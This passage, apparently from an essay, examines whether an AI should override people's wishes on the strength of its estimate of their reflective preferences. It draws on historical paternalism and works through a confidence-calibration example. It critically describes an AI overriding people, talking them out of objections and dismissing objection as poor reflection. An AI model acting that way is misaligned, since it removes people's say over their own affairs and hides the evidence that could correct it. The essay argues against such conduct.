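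Such an AI could also consult people on a scale that no government could, explaining a policy to each person, answering questions and recording objections. This weakens the case for acting on an estimate of what people would say, because the AI could ask them. Colonial officials could argue that they had no practical way to consult everyone. An AI in constant contact with people would have that excuse only in emergencies, or with people who cannot answer, such as unconscious patients.

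An AI also need not share rulers' motives, since it has no career to protect and no estate to staff with cheap labour. But its developers have interests. Askell and colleagues write that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success, and acknowledge that training could accidentally give it harmful values. Good motives would not be enough in any case, because Nyerere and the Danish officials in Greenland mostly seem to have meant well.

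Developers can test an AI in ways that nobody could test Stalin or Walter Freeman. Before giving a model any power, they can put it through thousands of imaginary cases, change one detail at a time, and see whether it treats a refusal differently when the person is poor or religious. This is an advantage if the model behaves in use as it did in the tests.

Greater intelligence is a weaker argument for letting AI systems override people than it may seem. Mills mentions a recent Anthropic breakthrough on a famous mathematical problem, and some insiders see such results as a sign that superintelligence is close. But mathematicians can check an AI's proof line by line, and nobody can check a claim about what you would want after a century of reflection that way. An AI's success with proofs is therefore little evidence that it would be right about what you would want.

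### What does not depend on the ruler being human

Some causes of failure, such as the loss of feedback, would affect any ruler. Chinese officials stopped reporting hunger because reporting it was dangerous, and an AI that people feared, or that controlled their income or medical care, would also receive fewer complaints than it should. Even without such fear or control, a very persuasive AI might talk people out of their objections, sound or unsound. Their agreement would then be almost worthless as evidence, like the gratitude of people in a re-education camp.

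An AI could also explain objections away, as Soviet psychiatrists and party officials did. An AI working from extrapolated preferences could easily conclude that anyone who objects has not learned or reflected enough, because the theory assumes that people's present wishes may differ from their extrapolated ones. If the AI treats objection as a sign of poor reflection and agreement as a sign of good reflection, no answer a person gives can show that its estimate was wrong. More computing power would not fix this, because the fault is in how the AI uses the evidence.

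Mistaken decisions would probably harm more people if an AI made them. Physicians in Allegheny County made very different decisions about similar patients. If one AI model had made all those decisions, any mistake in its judgement would have affected every patient. It would also have removed the differences between physicians that let researchers find that hospitalising borderline patients was probably harmful. An AI's operators could restore the comparison by randomising its decisions in doubtful cases, but they would first have to admit that those cases were doubtful.

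### What is an AI's confidence worth?

An AI that wants to override someone will usually be confident that it is right. How much that should reassure anyone depends on how often it is just as confident when it is wrong. Suppose that half of the overrides an AI considers would be right. It is highly confident in 90 percent of the right ones and 60 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 200 possible overrides, it is then highly confident in 90 of the 100 right ones and 60 of the 100 wrong ones, so the chance that a confident override is right is:

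90 / (90 + 60) = 0.60

The AI's confidence has raised the chance that an override is right from 50 percent to only 60 percent. That is enough to justify an override if a mistake would do about as much harm as a success would do good. If a mistake would do twice as much harm, the chance would need to be at least 67 percent. If only a quarter of the overrides would be right to begin with, the same confidence raises the chance to 33 percent.

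The result would be very different for an AI that was highly confident in only 10 percent of the wrong overrides. Its high confidence would raise the chance that an override was right from 50 to 90 percent. So how often an AI is confident when it is wrong matters more than how confident it is when it is right, and the AI cannot establish that frequency by consulting its own confidence again.

Outsiders could measure part of it by having an AI predict what people would choose after learning certain facts, recording its confidence, and then giving those people the facts and letting them choose. Thousands of trials would show how often its confident predictions failed, especially about people who had first said they wanted something else. The trials would cover only reflection that people can complete in days or perhaps years. For reflection that takes longer, nobody would have a figure to replace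 the 60 percent.
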